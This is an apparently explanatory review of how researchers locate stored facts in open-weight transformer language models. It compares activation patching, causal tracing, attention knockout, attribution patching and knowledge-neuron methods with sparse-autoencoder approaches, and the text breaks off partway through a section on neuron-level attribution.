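# Locating factual recall in open-weight language models without sparse autoencoders, compared with activation patching

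## What it means to locate a fact inside a transformer

A large language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", although the prompt does not contain that word. The answer has to come from the model's weights, the numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. Locating a fact means finding which weights store it and which steps of the computation retrieve it. This is a problem in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does from its internal computation rather than from its inputs and outputs alone.

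Researchers use several kinds of tools to locate a fact inside a transformer. Activation patching replaces an internal value in one run of the model with the value from another run and measures how the output changes. Ablation removes a component's contribution and measures how much worse the output gets. Other methods examine individual neurons, translate internal vectors into words, or change the weights. Sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that split a model's internal vectors into simpler parts, are also popular, but many researchers look for facts without them.

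### Facts, triples and prompts

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). A prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the model has to produce the object. The same triple can be worded as many different prompts, so researchers have to decide how reliably a model must answer before it counts as having the fact. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, wrote ten paraphrases for each way of asking and required an average probability above 0.6, after a correction for chance, on the first token of the right answer. Triples also have a direction. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, note that changing the city a model outputs for the Space Needle does not change what it outputs when the prompt starts from Seattle, so altering both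 takes two edits.

The same paper introduced CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records that later work on editing often reuses. Each record pairs a true triple with a false object to which the model initially assigns a lower probability. For example, if the triple states that the Space Needle is in Seattle, the false object might be Paris. Paraphrase prompts reword the original sentence. Neighbourhood prompts are about nearby subjects that share the true object, such as other landmarks in Seattle. Both are needed because a crude change to the weights can succeed on the original sentence but fail on others. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the model GPT-J on the false statements, it succeeded on 100% of them but got nearly 90% of the neighbourhood prompts wrong.

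### From the prompt to the word "Paris"

The models in question are decoder-only transformers, which predict one token at a time from the tokens before it. A token is a word or a fragment of a word; "The capital of France is" has roughly one per word. The model looks up a vector for each token, and that vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the residual stream at position $j$ after layer $i$ is

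$$r_j^{(i)} = r_j^{(i-1)} + a_j^{(i)} + m_j^{(i)},$$

where $a$ is the output of the layer's attention block and $m$ the output of its multi-layer perceptron, or MLP.

Attention moves information between positions. For each position, an attention head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of their information to the vector at that position. In "The capital of France is", the vector at "France" can therefore take up information from "The capital of" but not from "is". In "France has as its capital", the relation comes after "France", so whatever the layers add about France at that position cannot depend on the relation.

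The MLP processes each position separately, so it can't move information between positions. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position, "is", by an output matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. So if the information that points to Paris first arises at "France", attention in some layer has to carry it to "is" before the model computes the logits.

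Every block adds its output to the stream, so *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), writes the final vector as the token's embedding plus the outputs of all the attention blocks and MLPs at that position. This sum makes it sensible to ask how much a single component contributed. It is slightly idealised, because real models rescale the vector before each block and the survey treats that rescaling as fixed for a given input. The terms also depend on one another, since removing one changes the input to later blocks and therefore their outputs.

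### Neurons as keys and values

Much of the search for stored facts concentrates on the MLPs. An MLP multiplies its input by one matrix to get a longer vector, usually about four times as long according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). It then applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate and multiplies by a second matrix, the down-projection, to return to the original length. Each coordinate of the longer vector, just before the down-projection, is an MLP neuron. Leaving out constant terms, the output is a sum over neurons:

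$$m = \sum_i h_i\, v_i, \qquad h_i = f(x \cdot k_i).$$

Here $x$ is the MLP's input, $k_i$ is the vector of incoming weights for neuron $i$, and $v_i$ is its vector of outgoing weights. The neuron's activation $h_i$ depends on how well $x$ matches $k_i$ and determines how much of the fixed vector $v_i$ the neuron adds to the residual stream. In the gated MLPs of newer models such as Llama 3, $h_i$ is a product of two such matches, but the MLP's output is still a sum of the vectors $v_i$ weighted by $h_i$.

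In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) read this sum as a memory in which $k_i$ is a key that detects a pattern and $v_i$ is the value returned. They tested this on a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, trained on Wikipedia text. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, they collected the 25 training passages that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly shallow, such as a shared last word. In higher layers they were more often about meaning. For example, one neuron in layer 16 responded to passages about television shows.

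The evidence on values is weaker. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value vector by the output matrix to find its highest-scoring token, then compared that token with the one that followed the passage that most activated the neuron. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never matched. In the upper layers they matched 3.5% of the time, which is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but still a small minority. A typical passage also activated hundreds of neurons in a layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's highest-scoring token differed from that of every individual neuron. The formula is exact, but it does not imply that one neuron stores one fact.

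Meng and colleagues use "key" and "value" differently. Their key is the entire vector of neuron activations for a subject, and their value is the down-projection matrix's output for that vector. On this view, a fact can be stored in the matrix without belonging to any particular neuron, so "key-value memory" is not necessarily evidence that individual neurons hold facts.

### Storage, recall and readout

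Locating a fact inside a transformer can mean finding at least three things: where the weights hold the fact (storage), where computation brings it into the activations (recall), or where the model turns it into the output word (readout).

For the France prompt, Meng and colleagues hypothesized that MLPs in the middle layers add facts about France to the vector at the subject's last token, a stage now called enrichment. In their account, attention in higher layers then copies the result to the last position, where the model produces its output. They studied recall and storage separately, using causal tracing (a form of activation patching) to identify the modules that took part in recall and rewriting weights to study storage.

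An experiment can easily find one of these and miss the others. Suppose a researcher runs the model on "The capital of Italy is" and, in a late layer, replaces the vector at "is" with the vector from the France prompt. The output changes from "Rome" to "Paris". This shows that the answer has reached the last position by that layer, but not how it got there or which weights were responsible. An MLP at "is" may have produced the answer a layer earlier, or attention may have copied it from "France", where it had already been computed. The swap can't distinguish these cases because it replaces the whole vector.

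Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, raise this objection against patching and ablation generally and propose a way around it. They fine-tuned four models on synthetic facts about films and actors, then ran each original model with the fine-tuned weights swapped in only at selected token positions. Swapping at the first actor's name and at the last token nearly restored the fine-tuned model's performance. For some models and sentences, one of the two positions was enough. Swapping everywhere except those two gave accuracy near zero. For these facts, the models could retrieve the information both while processing the name and just before answering. It is less clear whether the same holds for facts from pretraining, since fine-tuning on about 10,000 templated examples is a rather different way to learn a fact.

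### Necessary, sufficient, specific

Elhelo and colleagues use the France triple to define three properties that a set of components can have. The components are necessary if setting those neurons and attention heads to zero makes the probability of "Paris" collapse. They are sufficient if pasting in their activations from the original prompt restores "Paris" after "France" has been replaced with a meaningless placeholder. They are specific if neither operation affects other facts, such as the capital of Italy. Elhelo and colleagues also require that the same fact survive when the question takes another format, such as multiple choice.

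Results on these tests vary in degree. The researchers zeroed the components they had found for countries' official languages in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. Accuracy on the targeted question fell by 29% to 89%, depending on the format, while everything else they checked changed by at most 8%.

A component can also have one of these properties without the others. Restoring the last vector at the final position always restores the answer, because the model computes its output from that vector alone, so we can't use this result to locate the fact. A component that holds the fact can fail the test of necessity if another component makes up for its loss. A head that every prompt depends on will look necessary for recalling the capital of France even if it holds nothing specific to that fact, which is why we also need to check other facts.

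Sufficiency also depends on what the rest of the model is doing. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) studied sums rather than facts, and tested a small set of neurons by replacing the activations of the other late-layer neurons with their averages. All the attention heads, and all the MLP neurons below layer 16, kept working normally. The neurons in the set are sufficient with those components intact. The placeholder test supports a different claim, though both are called sufficiency.

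Each of these tests needs a number for how strongly the model favours the answer. A common choice is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one:

$$\Delta = \text{logit}(\text{Paris}) - \text{logit}(\text{Rome}).$$

Arora and colleagues apply the logit difference, $\Delta$, to grammar, with "is" and "are" as the pair. By the definition of softmax, $\Delta$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. If an ablation lowers it from 5 to 1, "Paris" goes from about 148 times as likely as "Rome" to about 2.7 times. Accuracy would not change, because "Paris" is still more likely. Raw probability, which Meng and colleagues use, also changes very little when it starts close to 0 or 1. The drawback of the logit difference is that it depends on which wrong answer one picks. A component that promotes capital cities in general raises both logits,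 so its effect cancels out even though it helps the model answer.

### Learned dictionaries, and why some researchers avoid them

Single neurons are awkward units of analysis because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. One hypothesis, superposition, is that models represent more features than they have dimensions, so features have to share neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these features. It encodes an activation $h$ as a much longer list of feature strengths $z$, almost all of them zero, and reconstructs $h$ from that list. In the standard version, training minimises $\lVert h - D(z)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$, where $D$ is the decoder. The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises using many features at once. The learned set of features is called a dictionary. A transcoder is similar but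 predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its features describe what the layer computes and not just what a vector contains. Ideally, a feature from either method corresponds to something a person can name.

Some objections to using a dictionary concern computation. Researchers have to train one for each model and usually for each layer, and Arora and colleagues point out that following a model through its own training adds still more computation, whereas neurons come with the model. Other objections concern fidelity. A dictionary only approximates the model, and the part it fails to reconstruct ends up in an error term that nobody can interpret. In one 18-layer model that Barez and colleagues discuss, replacing all the MLPs with the output of a cross-layer transcoder preserved the top prediction on only about half of the prompts. A feature for words that start with S may also fail to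 fire on "short" because a narrower feature for "short" has absorbed part of it, and a feature in a small dictionary may split into several in a larger one. Often fewer than half the features recur when training starts from a different random seed, which seriously weakens any claim that the model stores a fact in a particular feature. Working without a dictionary avoids these problems but requires dealing with polysemantic neurons directly.

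### Why the work needs open weights

An outsider with access only to a chatbot's text can do little more than test whether the model gives the right capital. Patching requires overwriting activations during a run. Attribution requires running the computation backwards to get gradients, which are used to estimate each component's contribution without a separate intervention for each one. Editing requires access to the weight matrices. Some questions can only be answered with checkpoints from training. Elhelo and colleagues chose OLMo-3 because its developers had published these, and they examined 105 of them to see when each fact appeared.

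The evidence comes from a handful of model families. Meng and colleagues worked with GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). More recent studies mostly use Llama 3, Gemma and OLMo, though some still use Pythia and GPT-2 XL, and the models rarely exceed about 30 billion parameters. Other groups have already published sparse autoencoders for Llama and Gemma, so researchers can compare neurons with dictionary features in these models without first training a dictionary. As a result, most of the evidence on both neurons and dictionary features comes from these two families, and Barez and colleagues caution that nobody has established how far findings about sparse autoencoders apply to others.

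## The case for activation patching and ablation

Researchers use activation patching and ablation to test whether a component matters for a fact, by changing its activation and checking whether the model's answer changes. A neuron might respond to every mention of France and still have no influence on whether the model outputs "Paris". Researchers could discover this by intervening on the neuron, but not by only observing its activation.

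Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write the effect of intervening on a component $n$ as

$$I(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(n \leftarrow n(x^{\text{noise}})))\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}})\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the model and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how strongly its output favours the answer. The model recalls the fact on the prompt $x^{\text{clean}}$, and a second prompt, $x^{\text{noise}}$, supplies the replacement activation. The "do" means that the researcher overwrites $n$ and recomputes everything after it. For example, the clean prompt could be "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the second "The Colosseum is in". If overwriting an attention head's output makes "Paris" less likely, the head was contributing to the answer. Zero ablation works the same way but uses zero as the replacement.

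This version damages a working run. Researchers can also start from a damaged run and restore one clean activation to see how much of the answer returns.

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues took the restoring approach in causal tracing. They ran the model three times on each prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right answer is "Seattle":

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save all its activations.
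2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, and the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they corrupt the subject in the same way but overwrite one vector, $h_i^{(l)}$ at position $i$ and layer $l$, with its clean value. Later layers then recompute from there.

Let $o$ be the right answer, and let $P$, $P_*$ and $P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}$ be its probability in the three runs. The total effect of the corruption and the indirect effect of the restored vector are

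$$\text{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \text{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o].$$

Suppose "Seattle" has probability 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the restored run. The total effect is 0.8 and the indirect effect is 0.4, so one vector recovers half of what the noise destroyed. The average indirect effect, or AIE, is the mean over $N$ prompts:

$$\text{AIE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \text{IE}_k.$$

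The original experiment used GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and 1,000 statements that it completed correctly. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings, and the researchers drew it ten times for each statement. It lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, which they reported as a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 points on average. Restoring vectors in the last layers at the final position also had large effects, which was expected, but the effect at the subject, many layers earlier, was a new finding.

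Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of MLPs and attention blocks separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, the average indirect effect (AIE) peaked at 6.6 points for MLPs and 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the prompt's final token.

A restored vector could affect the answer directly or through what later MLPs add to it. To separate these routes, Meng and colleagues restored the vector but froze the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of it. Freezing attention instead did not produce this difference between layers. The answer therefore seemed to depend on what the middle-layer MLPs did to the subject's vector, and the researchers then tested this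 by rewriting one MLP's weights.

These averages include clear exceptions. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive vectors were at "Windows", and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric they were at "Mitsubishi". In another case, no group of MLPs at the subject was decisive. The model's answer that a person played the piano seemed to be a guess based on the word "performing" in the prompt, so a correct answer is not always evidence that the model looked up a fact about the subject.

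### Noise, metrics and windows

One objection to causal tracing is that it adds noise to the subject's embeddings, which produces inputs the model never saw in training. A restored activation might therefore repair a general breakdown without supplying the fact. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested this by comparing noise with replacing the subject with a similar one of the same length, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". They used 145 pairs of factual prompts and patched MLPs at the subject's last token in GPT-2 XL. They found a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but it was hardly visible with replaced subjects. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

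Zhang and Nanda's evidence that noise disrupts the model comes from a different task. In sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small uses certain attention heads to copy the right name, "Mary". On clean prompts, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on that name. Replacing a name kept this pattern but switched the roles of the two names, while adding noise split the attention almost evenly between them, 0.26 to 0.21. Zhang and Nanda then restored an earlier group of heads that steers the copying heads. This recovered the whole logit difference after a replacement but only about half of it after noise.

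In factual recall, part of the gap may have a simpler cause. Adding noise to "The Eiffel Tower" can hide that the subject is a landmark, whereas replacing the name with "The Colosseum" preserves that information. Restoring an activation after adding noise can therefore bring back general information about the subject along with the particular fact, and both would make "Paris" more likely.

Meng and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the corruption. The pattern held when they used noise that matched the mean and covariance of real embeddings, uniform noise, and noise extended to one token after the subject. But all these checks used random noise, so they don't answer the objection. Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the original peak is an illusion. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, replacing tokens gave a sharper peak than noise did.

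The choice of metric also changes the result. Zhang and Nanda compared the total MLP effect at the subject's last token with the total at its middle tokens. With replaced subjects, the last token's total was 4.33 times as large when they measured probability but only 1.22 times as large when they measured the logit difference. With noise, the ratio was 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for the logit difference, so the middle tokens had the larger total on the second metric. Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. If corruption has already reduced the answer's probability to 3%, such a component can lower it by at most three more percentage points.

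Restoring several layers together exaggerates the peak further. In the original setting, windows of three, five and ten layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. The layers in a window may jointly compute something none of them can compute alone, or restoring them together may keep corrupted information from re-entering between them. Either way, the effect belongs to the whole window and can't be attributed to its central layer.

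Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing the subject with another where possible, measuring the logit difference, and patching single layers before windows of layers. They also suggest corrupting different tokens, since this can reveal different components. Their results still support a role for the subject's MLPs in recall, but suggest that the original plots are not a reliable guide to a fact's layer.

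### Attention knockout and the three-stage account

Another approach avoids corrupted prompts. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) blocked attention between particular token positions. If the answer depends on information from the subject, cutting the attention connections that carry it should make the model less likely to answer correctly.

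Before the softmax, attention adds a mask $M$ to its scores. To stop position $r$ from reading position $c$ in the attention block that follows layer $\ell$, the researchers set

$$M_{rc}^{\ell+1,\,j} = -\infty \quad \text{for every head } j.$$

The softmax then gives that connection zero weight. This intervention is called attention knockout. Causal tracing looks for activations that can restore the answer, while knockout tests which transfers of information the answer depends on.

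Geva and colleagues applied knockout to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, testing each on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that it answered correctly. They blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Cutting the final position off from the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%. Cutting it off from the other words, which express the relation, reduced the probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest reduction in earlier layers than for the subject. The relation's information therefore seemed to reach the final position before the subject's. The order was the same when the relation came first in the sentence.

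To see what the subject's vector contained by then, the researchers converted it into vocabulary scores and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. They measured the share that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. At the subject's last token, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2 XL, the tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". The average of the subject's token embeddings gave a share of only 4.1%, so most of this information must have come from the layers.

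The researchers then removed the MLP or attention outputs at that position, ten layers at a time. Removing the early MLPs cut the share by about 88% on average, and removing attention cut it by less than 30%. This is the main evidence for enrichment, although the share counts words associated with the subject even if the prompt doesn't ask about them. The result also points to earlier MLPs than causal tracing did.

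The model still has to select one of these words. For 68.2% of prompts, at least one attention block at the final position produced an output whose top-scoring token was the model's eventual answer, compared with 31.3% for MLPs. When an attention block did this, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the block was not just copying the subject's top word. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the attention rate from 68.2% to 30.2%. Replacing the subject's vectors with versions from early layers lowered it by up to half, which suggests that attention relies on the earlier enrichment.

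Geva and colleagues combine these results into a three-stage account. First, early MLPs enrich the vector at the subject's last token. Second, attention brings the relation to the final position. Third, attention in the upper layers uses that relation to extract the answer from the enriched vector. For "Beats Music is owned by", the first stage would add many facts about Beats Music, and the last would pick out "Apple".

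The evidence is strongest for the claim that the answer depends on the subject and relation at different layers, and weaker for the claim that every fact takes this path. About a third of the prompts showed no extraction by attention, and Nief and colleagues found in weight-swapping experiments that models can also retrieve facts just before answering. Knockout can also fail to block information about the subject, which can move to another position in earlier layers and reach the end from there. Blocking several layers at once reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

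### Early attention in Qwen models

GPT-2 XL and GPT-J are old models, and later work shows their pattern does not hold in every model. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) applied causal tracing to 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 correctly answered prompts. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, restoring early MLP outputs at the subject's last token had a large effect. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on it, early attention had the larger effect.

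The freezing test produced a different result. Choe and colleagues restored a clean vector, then returned the most influential MLP or attention layers to their corrupted values. The table shows, to the nearest percent, how much of the average indirect effect disappeared.

| Model | MLPs frozen | Attention frozen |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 89% | 11% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 84% | 8% |
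| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84% | 0% |

By this test, MLPs matter far more in all four models. Choe and colleagues argue that freezing fails to suppress attention because information can take other routes. They therefore zeroed the outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were similar in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. In the two Qwen-based models, removing early attention caused a large drop in this count.

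Both results would make sense if early attention collects the parts of a name, giving the MLPs a clean subject to process. Restoring attention would then help, but the benefit would still depend on the MLPs. Choe and colleagues tested a related idea with 100 prompts whose subjects were single tokens, and the Qwen pattern remained, so assembling names can't be the whole explanation. They also couldn't explain the pattern by MLP size, the number or type of attention heads, or vocabulary size.

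The pattern is also less consistent across model families than the contrast between these four models suggests. In other Qwen models, causal tracing gave large effects for both early attention and early MLPs. Llama-3.2-3B depended on early attention in the zeroing test, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model built on Qwen gave inconsistent results. The tracing experiments corrupted inputs with noise and measured effects by probability, the two choices that Zhang and Nanda advise against. The zeroing test avoids both, but it counts related words rather than correct answers. Early attention is clearly worth studying in Qwen models, but these experiments do not establish that its weights store the facts.

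### From blocks to individual experts

Many newer models replace the MLP in a layer with a mixture of experts, a set of smaller MLPs from which a router selects a few for each token. Patching the whole block shows only the combined effect of the selected experts. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of individual experts in two models. For each token, Qwen3-30B-A3B uses eight of the 128 experts in a layer, and Mixtral-8x7B uses two of eight.

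They corrupted the subject with noise and measured the logit difference between the true object and a false one. For each model, they used 128 facts to choose a layer and an expert, then tested those choices on 128 others. To isolate expert $e$, they subtracted the block's output without that expert from its full output:

$$c_e(x) = \text{MoEOut}(x) - \text{MoEOut}_{\setminus e}(x).$$

They then computed the difference between the expert's clean and corrupted contributions, $\delta_e = c_e(x_{\text{clean}}) - c_e(x_{\text{noised}})$, and added it to the block's output in the corrupted run. The other experts kept their corrupted contributions, and the router's choices did not change.

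In Qwen3, restoring the whole block at layer 44 raised the logit difference by 0.901 on average. Restoring expert 69 alone raised it by 0.463, or 51.4% of the block's effect, which multiplies the odds of the true object over the false one by about 1.6. The expert's effect was 0.400 higher than the average for other active experts in that layer. When the researchers used the expert's contribution from a different fact, the logit difference fell by 0.032, so the original patch carried information suited to the fact being tested. But it never made the true object the model's top prediction.

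In Mixtral, by contrast, restoring the block at layer 19 raised the logit difference by 0.457, but the selected expert accounted for only 0.099 and did worse than the other active expert. The two experts chosen by the router together outperformed randomly sampled pairs by 0.303 on average. A successful patch of a whole block can therefore reflect either one useful expert or a group of them.

Both experiments intervened only at the final position, a late step in producing the answer after the model has processed the subject, so they cannot identify where the fact is stored. Lu and colleagues compare each expert with its neighbours, which is a narrower test of specificity than checking whether the intervention affects other facts. The two models also differ in training, tokenizer and selected facts, so the number of experts may not explain the difference between them.

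### Attribution patching

Lu and colleagues chose a layer before looking at experts, so they could have missed useful experts in other layers. Searching more widely soon takes a lot of compute because each patch needs its own run of the model. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model for one prompt of 1,024 tokens, which is too many to patch one by one.

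Attribution patching estimates these effects from a gradient. It multiplies the difference between a component's two activations by the slope of the output with respect to that component:

$$\hat I(n) = \big(n(x^{\text{noise}}) - n(x^{\text{clean}})\big)^{\top} \left.\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}\right|_{n=n(x^{\text{clean}})}.$$

Two forward passes give the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every component at once. This works well if the output changes almost linearly as the activation moves from one value to the other, but often it doesn't change that way.

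Kramár and colleagues identify two ways the estimate can miss important components. One occurs when attention is saturated. Suppose an attention weight is the sigmoid of a score that falls from 10 to 0. The weight falls from nearly 1 to 0.5, but the curve is so flat at 10 that the estimate predicts a fall of only 0.00045. To address this, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network.

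The other failure occurs when a component helps the answer directly but hurts it through later layers. If the two effects are +1.00 and −0.95, the total is 0.05. Overestimating the harmful effect by 5% makes the estimated total 0.0025, twenty times too small. Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the sizes of the resulting estimates. This requires an extra backward pass for each layer.

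Errors can also arise throughout the network after the patched component. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the difference between the true effect $\Delta$ and the estimate $\hat\Delta$ as

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \Phi(\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the activation, $H$ describes how the gradient itself changes, and $\Phi$ is a remainder. They calculate the first term without building the whole matrix $H$, at about three times the cost of a backward pass. If that term is small compared with $\hat\Delta$, the estimate is probably safe. If the two are similar in size, the estimate may even have the wrong sign. Adding the term corrects much of the error, and splitting a large change into small steps improves the correction. With five steps, the error fell by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B.

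Direct comparisons show why such checks are necessary. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates explained 27% of the variation in activation-patching scores for connections between components, and tended to be about twice as large as those scores. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the methods in two models that control robots, and in one of them, π0.5, the correlation was 0.089 and not statistically significant. That study was not about factual recall, but it shows that good agreement in one model doesn't guarantee it in another.

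Kramár and colleagues therefore use attribution patching to rank the components by estimated effect, then patch the highest-ranked ones directly. This removes false positives but misses any important component with a very low estimate. To check for these, they patch random groups of the remaining components and calculate how large an undetected effect could still be.

### Restoring recall in vision-language models

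In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) used both forms of patching to investigate a failure of factual recall in vision-language models, which often combine an image encoder with an existing language model, known as the backbone. The researchers kept only questions for which the model had correctly identified the picture. Even so, 11 of the 14 models they tested answered factual questions less accurately from a picture than the text-only comparison did from a name. LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, answered 19% correctly, against 30% for its backbone.

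Attribution patching indicated that, in the text-only backbones, early MLPs and attention at the name's tokens contributed to the answer, as did later layers at the final position. In three LLaVA-type models, only the later layers contributed. Both sites contributed in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lost little or no accuracy on pictures. Venhoff and colleagues propose that the LLaVA models lose accuracy because they recognise the object too late for the early MLPs to add facts about it.

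They tested this by giving the backbone the object's name and saving its early MLP outputs. They then inserted these outputs into the LLaVA model while it processed the picture. For each LLaVA model, they used 100 questions that it had answered incorrectly but its backbone had answered correctly. The patch recovered the correct answer to 35% of these questions on average. Inserting the same outputs at random positions recovered 16%, and copying the LLaVA model's own later activations into its earlier layers recovered 13%.

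This is good evidence that early MLP outputs can supply missing factual information, and it doesn't depend on repairing a noisy prompt. The 35% still needs some caution because of how the researchers chose the patch position. A picture has no tokens that correspond to the object's name, so they used gradients to find the position where the patch would most favour the backbone's answer. They did not do this for the random patches, so part of the advantage over them may come from the search. Even with the search, the patch did not recover most of the lost answers.

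## The case that single neurons hold facts, and its critics

Patching a whole MLP still leaves thousands of neurons that could be responsible for an answer. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) argued in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* that only a handful, which they called knowledge neurons, matter for any given fact. Their thesis extends the key-value reading of MLPs by claiming that researchers can identify the particular neurons behind a fact such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin).

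The original experiments used a version of BERT with 12 layers of 3,072 MLP neurons each, or 36,864 in total. BERT is an older kind of transformer that fills in blanks using the text on both sides. Research on factual recall has since moved to decoder-only models, so the original numbers are mainly of historical interest, but later researchers have reused the method.

### Finding the neurons for a fact

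Dai and colleagues gave BERT prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and scored every MLP neuron at the position of the blank. Let $\bar h$ be a neuron's normal activation on the prompt, and let $P(h)$ be the probability of the right answer when the researchers set that activation to $h$. The neuron's score is

$$\text{Attr} = \bar h \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar h)\, d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{\bar h}{20} \sum_{k=1}^{20} P'\!\left(\tfrac{k}{20}\,\bar h\right),$$

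where $P'$ is the slope of $P$. This method, called integrated gradients, averages the slope at 20 points between zero and the normal activation. Attribution patching uses the slope at a single point, so it can miss a neuron whose effect has levelled off there.

Because $P$ depends on only one activation here, the exact integral is $P(\bar h) - P(0)$. If "Dublin" has probability 0.40 normally and 0.30 when the neuron is set to zero, the neuron scores 0.10. The score therefore estimates the effect of zeroing that neuron alone, and as evidence it has the same limits as zero ablation.

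A neuron can also score highly because it helps with grammar or wording. To remove such neurons, Dai and colleagues compared paraphrases of the same fact:

1. They took several differently worded prompts for the fact, about nine on average.
2. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored more than 20% of the highest score.
3. They then kept only the neurons that appeared for more than 70% of the prompts.
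4. For each relation, they moved the 70% threshold up or down until the average fact had between two and five neurons.

The method found 4.13 neurons per fact on average, but its last step largely fixed that number in advance, so it is not evidence that BERT needs only about four. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts shared an average of 1.23 neurons if they had the same relation and 0.09 if they had different relations. Ranking neurons by activation instead gave overlaps of 2.85 and 1.92. Most of the knowledge neurons were in the top layers.

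### Suppressing and amplifying the neurons

Dai and colleagues tested the neurons on 27,738 facts covering 34 relations. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. Zeroing or doubling the neurons chosen by activation had almost no effect, lowering the probability by 1.47% and 1.27% respectively.

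The fall after suppression partly follows from the method, since the search picks neurons that should lower the probability when zeroed. The rise after doubling is better evidence because the search never uses activations above the normal value. In another test, the researchers collected sentences from the web that the search had not used. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on sentences that mentioned both the subject and the object, with the object blanked out, and 0.019 on sentences collected by subject alone, with a random word blanked out.

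These relative changes are modest. A 29% fall takes a probability of 0.60 to about 0.43, which may well leave the same answer as the top prediction. Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by subtracting the old answer's embedding from the neurons' outgoing weights and adding eight times the new answer's. The new answer became the top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none for random neurons. So the neurons clearly influence the answer, but most attempts to replace a fact through them failed.

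### Neurons in decoder models

Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, developed a cheaper score for GPT2-large and Llama-7B that needs no gradients. Let $x$ be the residual stream at the final position just before an MLP adds its output, and let $v$ be one neuron's contribution to that output. The neuron's score for the answer $w$ is

$$\text{Imp}(v) = \log p(w \mid x + v) - \log p(w \mid x).$$

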